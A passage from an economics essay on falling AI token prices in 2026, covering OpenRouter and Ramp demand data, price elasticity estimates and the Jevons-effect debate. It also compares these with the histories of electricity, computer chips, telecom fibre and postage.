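Customers who stayed with Sol saw the output price fall by two thirds, but those who always bought OpenAI's best model saw it rise from $30 to $50 with GPT-6 Astra and then fall to $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, still above the original price. Both groups may have got a better model than they had in July.

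### What buyers pay on average

Effective prices fell sharply during 2026. The Ramp and Silicon Data figures below come from *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Silicon Data is a research company that tracks token and chip prices.

| Index | What it covers | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | American businesses' purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic | Late February to October | −48%, from $1.22 |
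| Silicon Data | Many models, weighted by use | Late May to October | −54%, from $2.07 |
| OpenRouter | Paid use of its marketplace | Early January to late November | −84% |

Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter's, recorded a 23.2% fall in August alone (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

Cuts to list prices explain only part of these declines. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that agents also bring the average down because they reread so much cached text. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a million fresh input tokens cost $8 and a million cached ones cost 40 cents. If a customer's cached share of input rises from 50% to 95%, its average price per million input tokens falls 81%, from $4.20 to $0.78, with no change in list prices.

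Buyers also switched to cheaper models. Nicolas estimates from OpenRouter's charts that the average price per million tokens fell from $1.21 in January to $0.52 in October for closed models, and from $0.28 to $0.084 for open-weight models. Open-weight models' share of paid tokens rose from 32% to 70% over the same period. These figures imply that the overall average price fell by 76%, from about $0.91 to $0.21. If open-weight models had kept their January share, the average would have fallen by 58%.

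### What buyers wanted in 2025

Demirer and colleagues studied demand before most of these price cuts. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages, with complete daily data from January 2025. They also had Microsoft's records of which companies used which models on its Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and Azure's include more established ones.

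The researchers compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for Intelligence Index scores and other features. Open-weight models were 85% to 91% cheaper than closed ones, depending on which other features they included, and the paper rounds this to 90%. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The researchers suggest that the index may not measure some qualities buyers care about, or that buyers worried about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

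Buyers' demand for capability depended on the task. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, followed by those used for science at 0.47. Models used for trivia averaged 0.37, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Few customers in any field bought the best model available. Even at the 90th percentile of tokens, ranked by model score, the model scored about 0.6, while the best scored more than 0.7.

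Prices varied more than scores did. Customers working on search engine optimisation (getting a website to rank higher in search results) paid $1.40 per million input tokens. Those doing legal work paid $0.16, slightly less than those doing translation. This is further evidence that valuable work doesn't automatically lead to high spending per token, though OpenRouter's legal users may not be typical of law firms.

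In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best coding models of early 2025, took almost all its use from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was released. Two cheaper models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, quickly became popular without visibly taking use from their competitors, so they seem to have added to the market. This is weak evidence, since it covers 20 days on either side of each release and some coding apps offered Grok free.

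### An elasticity just above one

It's hard to tell from ordinary sales data how much a lower price increases use, because the best models are often both expensive and popular. A simple comparison on OpenRouter gives a price elasticity of 0.55, which understates how sensitive buyers are to price.

Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. The model is identical everywhere, so differences in its capability can't explain why one host sells more than another. In simplified form, they estimated

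log *Q* = −*ε* × log *P* + *a* + *b* + *c*

where *Q* is the number of tokens a host sells in a day, *P* is its price and *ε* is the elasticity. The term *a* covers anything that affects every host of that model on that day, such as a sudden rise in its popularity. The term *b* covers lasting differences between hosts, and *c* covers speed, delay and the amount of text a host accepts at once. What remains is how many tokens a host gains when it lowers its price relative to the model's other hosts.

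The 32,539 daily observations give an estimated elasticity of 1.11. A host that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens, so its revenue barely changed. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be below one.

The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because a host that cuts its price takes some of its new business from other hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 million more, of which 8 million would have gone to the other. The first host's elasticity is 1.1. Total sales rise by 3 million tokens, or 1.5%, and the average price falls by 5%, so the market's elasticity is 0.3.

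OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response was automatic. And the method measures only what happens within days. A company that sees token prices fall in March may not have a new product using them until the following year. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but draw no conclusion about the longer run.

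### Why OpenRouter's boom doesn't settle the question

OpenRouter's record for 2026 suggests a much stronger response. Between early January and late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold, spending grew 8.4-fold and the average price fell by 84%. If the price were the only thing that changed, the elasticity would be

*ε* = ln(52) / ln(1/0.16) ≈ 2.2

However, better models and new agents would have increased use even at January's prices. If the true elasticity were one, the lower price would have multiplied token use by about 6.2 and other factors by 8.4. If other factors multiplied use by more than 8.4, the elasticity was below one.

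Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, while the weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion. The number of tokens used by agents therefore grew roughly 190-fold, and all other use grew about twelvefold. Some of that growth came from lower prices, but some came from agents that could finish jobs they would have failed a year earlier, and some presumably came from new customers. The growth of agents also lowered the average price, because it increased caching.

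A temporary discount on OpenRouter gives a cleaner test. From July 27 to August 14, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna there but left Sol at its list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol rose only 10%. If Luna's discount matched the 80% cut in its list price, spending on it nearly tripled, which implies a price elasticity of about 1.6.

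That elasticity describes demand for Luna, not for the whole market. Most of the share that OpenAI's discounted models gained came from other developers. If those developers also cut their prices, OpenAI could lose that share and still be charging the lower price.

### Spending flattens in the autumn

The link between lower prices and higher spending weakened during the year. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity as 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16. In the last four weeks of that period, use rose 39% from the previous four weeks, but spending didn't grow.

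These data show the elasticity approaching one, not falling "ever closer to zero" as Kedrosky (2026) says in *Chart of the Day*. When spending stays flat as prices fall, use is rising just enough to offset the lower price. At an elasticity of zero, use wouldn't have risen and spending would have fallen by more than a quarter.

Ramp's customers followed a similar path. Their average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Growth was 42% in July and 1.5% over August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. The October figures below come from Kharazian, and the November figures come from Kharazian's *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026).

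| Monthly change in spending | All sellers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | +1.65% | +2.1% | +0.5% |
| November | +0.6% | −6.2% | +5.5% |

The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by 21% in October. If the price and spending figures cover the same purchases, customers used about 29% more tokens for 1.65% more money. Thanksgiving probably held spending down in November, so that month's figure may understate demand.

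If customers would have used just as much at the old prices, price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million and its growth for the quarter by about five percentage points. The actual loss may have been smaller, because some customers would have used less or gone to OpenAI.

### The dispute over the Jevons effect

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. Investors in AI often cite this Jevons effect as a reason to expect cheaper tokens to raise revenue.

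In the Jevons analogy, computing capacity is the equivalent of coal, and tokens are what that capacity produces. A rise in token use therefore doesn't prove that the Jevons effect is at work, because more efficient models could produce the extra tokens with fewer chips. Investors care about dollars, as Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, and a rise in computing doesn't guarantee more revenue, since competition can push down the price of using it.

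In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calling the growth in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". As evidence, the article cited a Silicon Data index that had doubled since late 2025, which it treated as a measure of spending. But Phillips describes what is evidently the same index as an average price per token. If so, buyers were moving to more expensive tokens, which is a sign of demand for better models rather than a response to falling prices.

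*AI交易裂缝扩大* (许, 2026) reports that by October, Slok thought demand for computing might be unlimited only when computing was almost free. He also said businesses were highly sensitive to price and would use less or switch to open-weight models if prices rose even slightly. High sensitivity alone would help sellers, because price cuts would raise revenue. But it hurts them if customers are mostly choosing between sellers, as they were during the Luna discount, and don't use much more AI in total.

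In September, Goldman Sachs reportedly estimated that total token demand had grown about 18-fold since December, but that demand for high-margin frontier models had grown only half as fast. The bank warned that token use must grow faster than prices fall if technology companies are to keep investing in data centres. It calculated that the return on invested capital for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had fallen from 40% to 25%, the lowest since its data began in 2016.

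Kharazian argues that companies' demand for AI has limits. A typical Ramp customer's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, but only 6.8% a month by the eighteenth month. Kharazian told Phillips in November that the heaviest users were also slowing their spending the most. If the companies with the most experience of AI are the first to slow their spending, newer customers may later do the same.

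*Jevons or Bust*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that demand has repeatedly seemed to level off, then risen further when a new model arrived. The firm is less sure that price limits demand. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), also presents evidence for growth. Token use in Ramp's data rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold, and Anthropic's sales rose 13.6-fold. Tunguz considers it an open question whether this growth will produce enough revenue to pay for the data centres.

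Andreessen Horowitz's argument doesn't depend on the Jevons effect. Lower prices lead buyers to find more uses for the same product, but a better model may also make them want more at any price. Suppose lower prices alone would cut a seller's revenue by 10%, but a new model raises demand by 30% at every price. Revenue then grows by 17%, even though the elasticity is below one. However, the seller has to keep paying to train new models, and each one has to be good enough to make buyers want more.

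Businesses adopted Anthropic's Fable 5 more slowly than Kharazian had expected, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. But companies do shift their spending toward more expensive models as they gain experience. In Ramp's data, models that cost more than $15 per million output tokens account for 25.2% of a company's AI spending after its first month and 64% by its twenty-first. Companies with 21 months of records were early adopters, so later customers may not follow the same pattern.

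In September, Kharazian said the slowdown reflected both price cuts and customers moving to cheaper models such as Terra and Sonnet (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Frontier models' share of usage had fallen from about 53% in early August to 45% a month later. By December, Kharazian thought price cuts at every level of capability were the better explanation. That would be more encouraging for sellers of frontier models, because it would mean customers still want the best models but are paying less for them.

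### What holds prices up and what pushes them down

Phillips reports that token prices fell during the year even though the cost of renting AI chips rose, and concludes that the industry is losing more and more money on what it sells. Scarce chips should keep prices up, and Tunguz notes that Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026 and still not have enough capacity.

The two price trends don't prove that, because a chip can produce far more tokens than it used to. If the rent for a chip rises by 20% and better software triples its output, the chip cost of a token falls by 60%. Du attributes almost all of the past decline in costs to better software and model design rather than cheaper hardware. Anthropic, at least, seems to have room to cut prices further. Nicolas cites readings of its prospectus that put its gross margin at 85%, or about 65% after subtracting payments to cloud companies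 and the cost of serving free users.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war, although a market with so few sellers might be expected to keep prices high. The two companies receive 86% of corporate AI spending, up from 67% a year earlier, according to Nicolas. Between August 1 and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% to 48 cents per million tokens, and Anthropic's fell by 22% to 90 cents, Roytburg reports. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, may add to the pressure on prices. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%.

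Companies tend to settle on one model. In the Azure data, about half of the companies used only one in a given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their use to a single model. But they may not stay with it for long. Kharazian told Phillips that a new release can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one seller to another. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed ten months earlier.

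Software that chooses a model automatically makes switching even easier. Google's Gemini agent picks a model for each job by quality and cost, and can choose Anthropic's Claude over Google's own models (Patience 2026, *Patience on AI*). Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* finds that such routing is becoming a standard feature of coding tools and data platforms. Ramp also offers routing, so it has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to watch their token spending.

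Open-weight models probably limit prices more than their sales suggest. They account for only 1% of spending in Ramp's data, which leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers. Kharazian compares them to budget airlines, which force larger airlines to lower their fares even on routes where few passengers switch. Patience makes the same argument. The timing of OpenAI's July price cuts fits this argument. 许 reports that they came three days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.

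On OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching between models is easy, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Closed models' share of spending fell much less, from about 90% in January (if Nicolas's figures are right) to nearly three quarters. Total spending grew so much that closed models' revenue there still rose about sevenfold.

Closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open-weight ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October, which Nicolas sees as a sign of growing pricing power. But the buyer's rule depends on the gap in dollars, which narrowed from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents. For a task that needs ten million tokens on either kind of model, the premium fell from $9.30 to about $4.40. A closed model with a ten-point lead in success rate was therefore worth using only if a completed task was worth more than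 $93 in January, or more than $44 in October.

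## Electricity and computer chips, where revenue grew as prices fell

Electricity companies and chip makers took in far more money as their products got cheaper. Each industry began with a small group of customers who paid high prices, as software teams have for AI. The two industries' revenue grew for different reasons, and much of the benefit went to their customers.

### Electricity begins with lighting

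Thomas Edison opened the first commercial power station in New York in 1882 to light the buildings around it. Early customers were mostly shops, offices and wealthy households, who paid more for electric light than for gas because it was brighter and more fashionable. Platt's history of electricity in Chicago, *The Electric City* (1991), reports that the average home there still paid 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1898. A kilowatt-hour runs a 100-watt lamp for ten hours.

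Gould's *Electric Light and Power* (1946) compiles national figures from government censuses. The table shows electricity generated up to 1917 and electricity sold from 1917 on, so 1917 appears twice.

| Year | Billion kilowatt-hours | Revenue | Average price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 2.5 | $84 million | 3.4 cents |
| 1907 | 5.9 | $170 million | 2.9 cents |
| 1912 | 11.6 | $287 million | 2.5 cents |
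| 1917, generated | 25.4 | $502 million | 2.0 cents |
| 1917, sold | 23.4 | $515 million | 2.2 cents |
| 1922 | 35.3 | $1,016 million | 2.9 cents |
| 1927 | 63.7 | $1,669 million | 2.6 cents |

Between 1902 and 1917, the average price of electricity fell by 41% and revenue grew sixfold. The average price fell partly because sales shifted toward electric motors, for which power companies charged much less than for lighting. Lighting's share of revenue fell from 85% to 61%, while the share from motors rose from 12% to 34%. In 1917, lighting customers paid an average of 5.5 cents and industrial customers 1.2 cents.

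Lamps also became more efficient, and the average lamp sold in 1920 needed about a third as much electricity as a 1900 lamp to produce the same light. That could have hurt the power companies, just as a model that needs fewer tokens per task could hurt an AI company. But revenue from lighting quadrupled between 1902 and 1917, as more people got electric light and used more of it.

Revenue more than tripled in the ten years after 1917, even though the average price rose. Other prices rose too, and electricity rates fell substantially in real terms from about the time of the First World War, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). The average rose because lighting and household use, the most expensive category, grew from 24% to 36% of the electricity sold. With the 1917 mix, the average price in 1927 would have been 2.18 cents, almost the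 same as ten years earlier.

New appliances made much of that household growth possible. Power stations had once run only in the evening, and some companies tested daytime service on Tuesdays, the traditional ironing day, to encourage people to buy electric irons. Between 1926 and 1930, the average household rate fell from 7.0 to 6.0 cents, household use rose by 59%, and revenue from homes rose by 37%. Some of the growth in use and revenue came from newly connected homes rather than existing customers using more.

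Selling to households also made utilities' revenue steadier. Large commercial and industrial customers used 28% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, because of the Depression, while homes used 21% more.

### Insull looks for customers at other hours

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, ran the Chicago Edison Company. The company had to own enough equipment to meet demand in the early evening, when everyone turned on their lights, and much of that equipment stood idle for the rest of the day. Storing electricity in batteries was expensive and inefficient. Interest made up about 70% of the company's expenses, and it was due whether or not the generators were running.

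In 1894, Insull learned of a meter, invented by Arthur Wright in England, that recorded a customer's highest demand as well as total use. Chicago Edison used it to charge two rates. Customers paid a high rate for an initial amount of electricity, which depended on their highest demand, and a much lower rate for the rest. The high rate covered the cost of the equipment that the company kept ready for them.

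An invented example shows why the hours mattered so much. Suppose a kilowatt of generating capacity costs $100 a year, and each kilowatt-hour costs another cent in coal and labour. A shop uses one kilowatt for three hours every evening, or 1,095 kilowatt-hours a year. If the shop is the only customer, it has to pay 10.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover both costs.

Now a factory wants one kilowatt for eight daytime hours on 300 days a year. The same generator can serve both customers. If the factory pays three cents per kilowatt-hour, the company has $48 a year left after the cost of coal and labour, which lets it cut the shop's price to 5.7 cents. If the factory also worked in the evening, the company would need a second kilowatt of capacity and would lose money charging the factory three cents.

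Insull's two rates cut the average Chicago household's price by 32% in 1898, to 13.33 cents. To find more customers, his company installed six lighting outlets in homes for free and gave landlords a discount for each tenant they signed up. From 1902 it also sold electricity to streetcar and elevated railway companies at very low rates. The railways' evening rush hour overlapped with the demand for lighting, but they also used power in the morning. By 1909 they were using almost twice as much electricity as all of the company's other customers combined.

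Large buildings could also generate their own electricity, much as a company today can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Chicago businesses installed 121 generating plants of their own in 1900 but only 17 in 1910. Many of these buildings already had boilers for heating, which made generating electricity cheap, so Insull set up a company to sell them steam heat as well.

AI companies use a simpler version of Insull's pricing when they charge half price for work that can wait. They could also lower prices at weekends, when business customers leave many chips idle.

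### Why factories took decades to benefit

An American factory first used an electric motor in about 1883. Electricity supplied only 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 but 80% by 1930, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David uses this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity in the 1980s. He argues that electric generators were a common sight in 1900, but their effects did not yet show in economic statistics.

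*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories adopted electric power. Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines. Many manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

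Later factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and then each machine. The last step brought the largest gains, because the machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft. Manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David and Wright argue that many companies waited because their old factories still worked, and tearing them down just to get cheaper power would have lost money.

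For about 30 years, American manufacturers' output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the improvement reached 13 of the 14 main industrial groups. Electricity was one cause. Companies also had a strong reason to use labour better, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier.

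Software companies may be at a similar stage if they have added coding agents but still review and release software as they did before. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, warns that such changes usually take decades and may not raise productivity at first.

But the power companies' revenue from motors rose from $9.9 million in 1902 to $161.2 million in 1917, before these productivity gains arrived. Many factories found electricity worth buying even as a direct replacement for steam. In 1891 it was usually cheaper than steam for factories that needed only a little power, and printers and clothing makers valued its cleanliness and steady speed. Customers may likewise keep buying AI while productivity statistics are weak, as long as its first uses pay for themselves.

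### Regulated monopoly

Insull wanted his company to be Chicago's only electricity supplier. In 1897 and 1898 he bought the companies that supplied the city's residential areas through overhead wires. According to Platt's figures, Insull paid $2.6 million for companies and a franchise with $1.15 million of tangible property. More than half the money therefore went on goodwill, which presumably included the value of having no competitors.

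In 1898 Insull also asked for regulation, proposing that public authorities grant each company an exclusive franchise and set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. State regulation later replaced much of the cities' control. David and Wright say this shift helped utilities raise money and connect their power stations over large regions, which lowered costs.

Under that arrangement, customers should get most of the benefit when generating electricity becomes cheaper, because the regulator can lower the price. A utility can still increase its profit by serving more customers with more equipment. Insull's companies grew rapidly this way, though he lost control of them during the Depression. Factories kept much of the value of their new layouts, since a power company couldn't charge a manufacturer more for arranging its machines well.

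Monopoly also let power companies charge customers very different prices for the same product. In 1917, lighting customers couldn't buy electricity at the industrial rate, which was less than a quarter of theirs. An AI company that charged law firms four times as much as software companies for the same model would probably lose the law firms to a competitor or a reseller.

### Two centuries of cheaper computing

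Computing prices fell much further than electricity prices. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of standard calculations by hand, on mechanical calculators and on electronic computers. In 2006 dollars, a million calculations cost $458 by hand, about three cents on a typical 1960s computer, and roughly one seven-billionth of a dollar on one from the early 2000s.

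The first buyers of mechanical calculators were insurance companies and scientists, who had a lot of arithmetic to do. They bought the arithmometer, which was as big as an upright piano. Manufacturers had made about 500 of them by 1865. Ordinary businesses followed when bookkeeping machines improved. In 1909 Burroughs reported that a clerk on $8 a week could add a column of figures six times as fast with its machine. Manufacturers made about 6,700 calculators in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. People later used electronic computers for other work too, such as weather forecasting, email and medical imaging.

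The cost of a calculation fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47% a year after that. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost has kept falling quickly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. At the post-1980 rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes about 11 years. Demirer and colleagues found a reduction that large over two years for models as capable as GPT-4.

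Chip makers' revenue grew too. Worldwide chip sales were about $50 billion in 1990, $200 billion in 2000, $300 billion in 2010 and more than $600 billion in 2024. If *ε* is the price elasticity of demand and the price falls from *P*₀ to *P*₁, revenue changes by a factor of

(*P*₀ / *P*₁)^(*ε* − 1)

At Nordhaus's post-1980 rate, the cost of a calculation falls about 600-fold in a decade. An elasticity of only 1.2 would then multiply revenue by 3.6, close to the fourfold growth of the 1990s. With an elasticity of 0.9, revenue would fall by almost half, so a small difference in elasticity has a large effect on sellers when prices fall this fast.

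The same calculation gives an elasticity of about 1.06 for the 2000s, when chip revenue rose by only half, and 4.4 for American electricity between 1902 and 1917. None of these figures truly measures how buyers respond to price, because population growth and inventions such as the mobile phone also increased demand. Nordhaus also measured the cost of whole computers, not just their chips. Still, the slower growth of the 2000s shows that rapidly falling prices don't guarantee rapidly growing revenue.

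### Why the newest chips stayed expensive

A chip maker can keep the price of its best chip roughly level while improving the chip. Intel charged a little under $1,000 for its first Pentium processor in 1993 and about the same for its fastest Pentium III in 2000. The newer chip's clock speed was about 15 times as high. By 2000, hardly anyone would have paid $1,000 for the 1993 chip. Prices of frontier models have followed a similar pattern.

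Computer buyers also paid for more than speed. Nordhaus compares his results with the official American price index for computers, which adjusts for changes in their features. Between 1969 and 2004, the official index fell by about 21% a year relative to other prices, while his measure of the cost of computing fell by roughly 40% a year. One possible reason for the gap is that buyers cared about memory, network connections and whether a computer could run their existing software. Speed tests therefore measured only part of a computer's value, and AI test scores may likewise measure only part of a model's value.

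Chip makers needed increasingly expensive factories to stay at the frontier. Evans cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years, which would be a 32-fold rise over 20 years. If chip revenue grew fourfold in that time and the same share of it paid for leading factories, the industry could afford only an eighth as many. Evans says the number of companies at the frontier has fallen from dozens to one, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design.

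TSMC earned $53 billion last year, less than half of Apple's profit. Evans takes this as evidence that even a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips doesn't capture most of the value that technology companies create. But Apple is one of the most profitable companies in the world, and $53 billion is a very good profit for a manufacturer. An AI company in TSMC's position would also be doing very well.

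If the cost of training frontier models keeps rising, their developers could also dwindle to one or two. That isn't happening yet. Evans notes that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies both returned to the AI leaderboards in the first half of 2026. A competitor to TSMC would also need its own factory, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones.

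### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared the company both to electricity utilities and to Microsoft's Windows, which has far higher profit margins. Evans objects that such analogies can't predict anything. In the early days of smartphones, many people wrongly expected Android to defeat the iPhone because Windows PCs had defeated the Mac. But history can still disprove a general rule, and the history of electricity and chips disproves the idea that a seller's revenue must shrink when its prices fall. That gives sellers of frontier models some reason for optimism.

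Several differences affect how much of that optimism is justified.

| | Electricity, 1880s–1930 | Computer chips | AI tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more unit | Mostly fuel, if a generator is idle | Materials and factory time | Electricity and time on a chip |
| Life of the product | Customers use it at once | Several years | Customers use it at once |
| Main substitutes | Gas, steam and private generators | Older chips and competing designs | Cheaper models and competing frontier models |
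| Price regulation | Public authorities set many rates | Usually none | None |

Extra tokens are cheap to produce while a seller has idle chips, as extra electricity was for Insull. Once all the chips are in use, the seller has to buy more, and Evans says nobody knows whether AI servers will stay useful for five years or seven. The owner of a $1 billion power station that lasts 30 years would have to recover about $33 million a year before interest, compared with $200 million a year for $1 billion of AI servers that last five years.

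A kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1930 was no better than one in 1900, so a power company could keep selling the same product while its customers bought better lamps and motors. AI companies have to improve the product themselves, like chip makers, who lose their best customers if a competitor's next chip is faster.

Because chips last for years, buyers have a reason to wait for better or cheaper ones. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity, yet American businesses adopted information technology more slowly. They suggest that the rapid price decline may have encouraged companies to delay. A company that expects a $1,000 computer to cost $530 next year can save $470 by waiting, so it should buy now only if a year's use is worth more than that.

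A company buying tokens gains much less by waiting for prices to fall than a company buying computers did, because it can use a model now and move to a cheaper one next month. That should help AI spread faster than computers did, but it also makes model providers' revenue less secure. A factory that had installed motors and wiring could hardly go back to steam when electricity rates rose, while a company using an AI model can often switch to another by changing a few settings.

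## Fibre and mobile data, where traffic grew much faster than revenue

Long-distance internet carriers and mobile operators also cut their prices, and use of their networks multiplied, but they did much worse than power companies and chip makers. Many of the fibre carriers went bankrupt. The mobile operators survived, but their revenue hardly grew.

### The forecast behind the fibre boom

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the American telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. New long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost $70 billion to $100 billion, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *The many paradoxes of broadband*. Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory and later at the University of Minnesota, was among the first to question the forecast behind this spending.

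The forecast was that internet traffic would keep doubling about every three months. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the figure to UUNet, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. People familiar with UUNet said it routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online, but after that it roughly doubled each year.

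Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six years. If traffic had grown that much between 1994 and 2000, each of 500 million internet users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

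Internet traffic was also a small part of what the long-distance networks carried. The table shows demand four years later, calculated from the shares and growth rates in Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Annual growth | Demand, end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
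| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same period, carriers increased their total miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment raised the capacity of each strand 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had kept doubling every three months, it alone would have needed about 6,500 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network, far more than even the new capacity.

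Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use by 2002. Not all of the rest was waste, since internet backbones, the main long-distance links, normally run at 10% to 15% of capacity, as Odlyzko (2003) found in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that American carriers didn't build too many miles of network, and finds an excess only in the capacity they swapped with or leased from each other. But those deals still put many competitors on the same routes.

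### Price wars and bankruptcies

Some European cities had as many as 20 wholesale bandwidth sellers by 2002, according to *Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002). The newest networks had the lowest costs, so their owners undercut older competitors, many of whom matched every cut. Prices on most routes fell by more than 90% in two to three years.

Some carriers had expected lower prices to raise revenue. Jim Crowe, the head of Level 3, used to cite studies that put the price elasticity of demand for bandwidth at three or four. At an elasticity of three, a 90% price cut would raise revenue 100-fold, but revenue didn't rise. Odlyzko says the studies used the long-term relationship between price and use to predict how buyers would respond to a sudden cut, although that relationship also reflects new technology and its gradual spread. The elasticity of 2.2 that OpenRouter's 2026 figures seem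 to imply has the same weakness.

An older example shows how long the full response can take. Britain introduced cheap flat-rate postage in 1840. Odlyzko, in *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, gives the results:

| Year | Letters | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 76 million | £2.4 million | £1.6 million |
| 1840 | 169 million | £1.4 million | £0.5 million |
| 1851 | 361 million | £2.4 million | £1.1 million |

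Average revenue per letter fell by 74% in the first year. The implied elasticity is 0.6 for that year and 1.0 for the whole period to 1851, although population growth and railways presumably also increased the number of letters. A carrier with large debts couldn't wait 11 years for its revenue to recover, as the Post Office did.

Global Crossing, 360networks, KPNQwest and Williams had all filed for bankruptcy by August 2002. An Atlantic cable that 360networks built for $850 million sold for $18 million. If the construction cost is spread over ten years without interest and operating costs are $10 million a year, 360networks would have needed $95 million a year in revenue to break even. The buyer needed only $11.8 million, so it could make a profit at prices too low to cover 360networks' costs.

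Global Crossing failed even though its forecast of demand was about right. Odlyzko (2023) wrote to a network engineers' mailing list that the company had planned for traffic to double each year. Its mistake was to assume that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. The cables that entered service in 1998 cost $1.4 billion to build, while those from 2001 cost $13.0 billion, according to Lightwave's *Submarine cable construction boom finally over, says TeleGeography* (2003). An AI company that predicts its market correctly could also lose money if its competitors build too many data centres.

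Meanwhile, American revenue from telecom services grew from $190 billion in 1995 to $302 billion in 2001, and fell by only 2.7% in 2002. Mobile phone companies were booming and local phone companies were stable. The worst losses were among new long-distance carriers and their equipment suppliers.

### What became of the cables

Cablefax reports that international demand for bandwidth grew more than 22-fold in the seven years to about 2009, and that carriers met it mainly by adding wavelengths of light to their existing networks. Some of the overbuilding was therefore eventually useful, though often to owners who had bought the networks cheaply.

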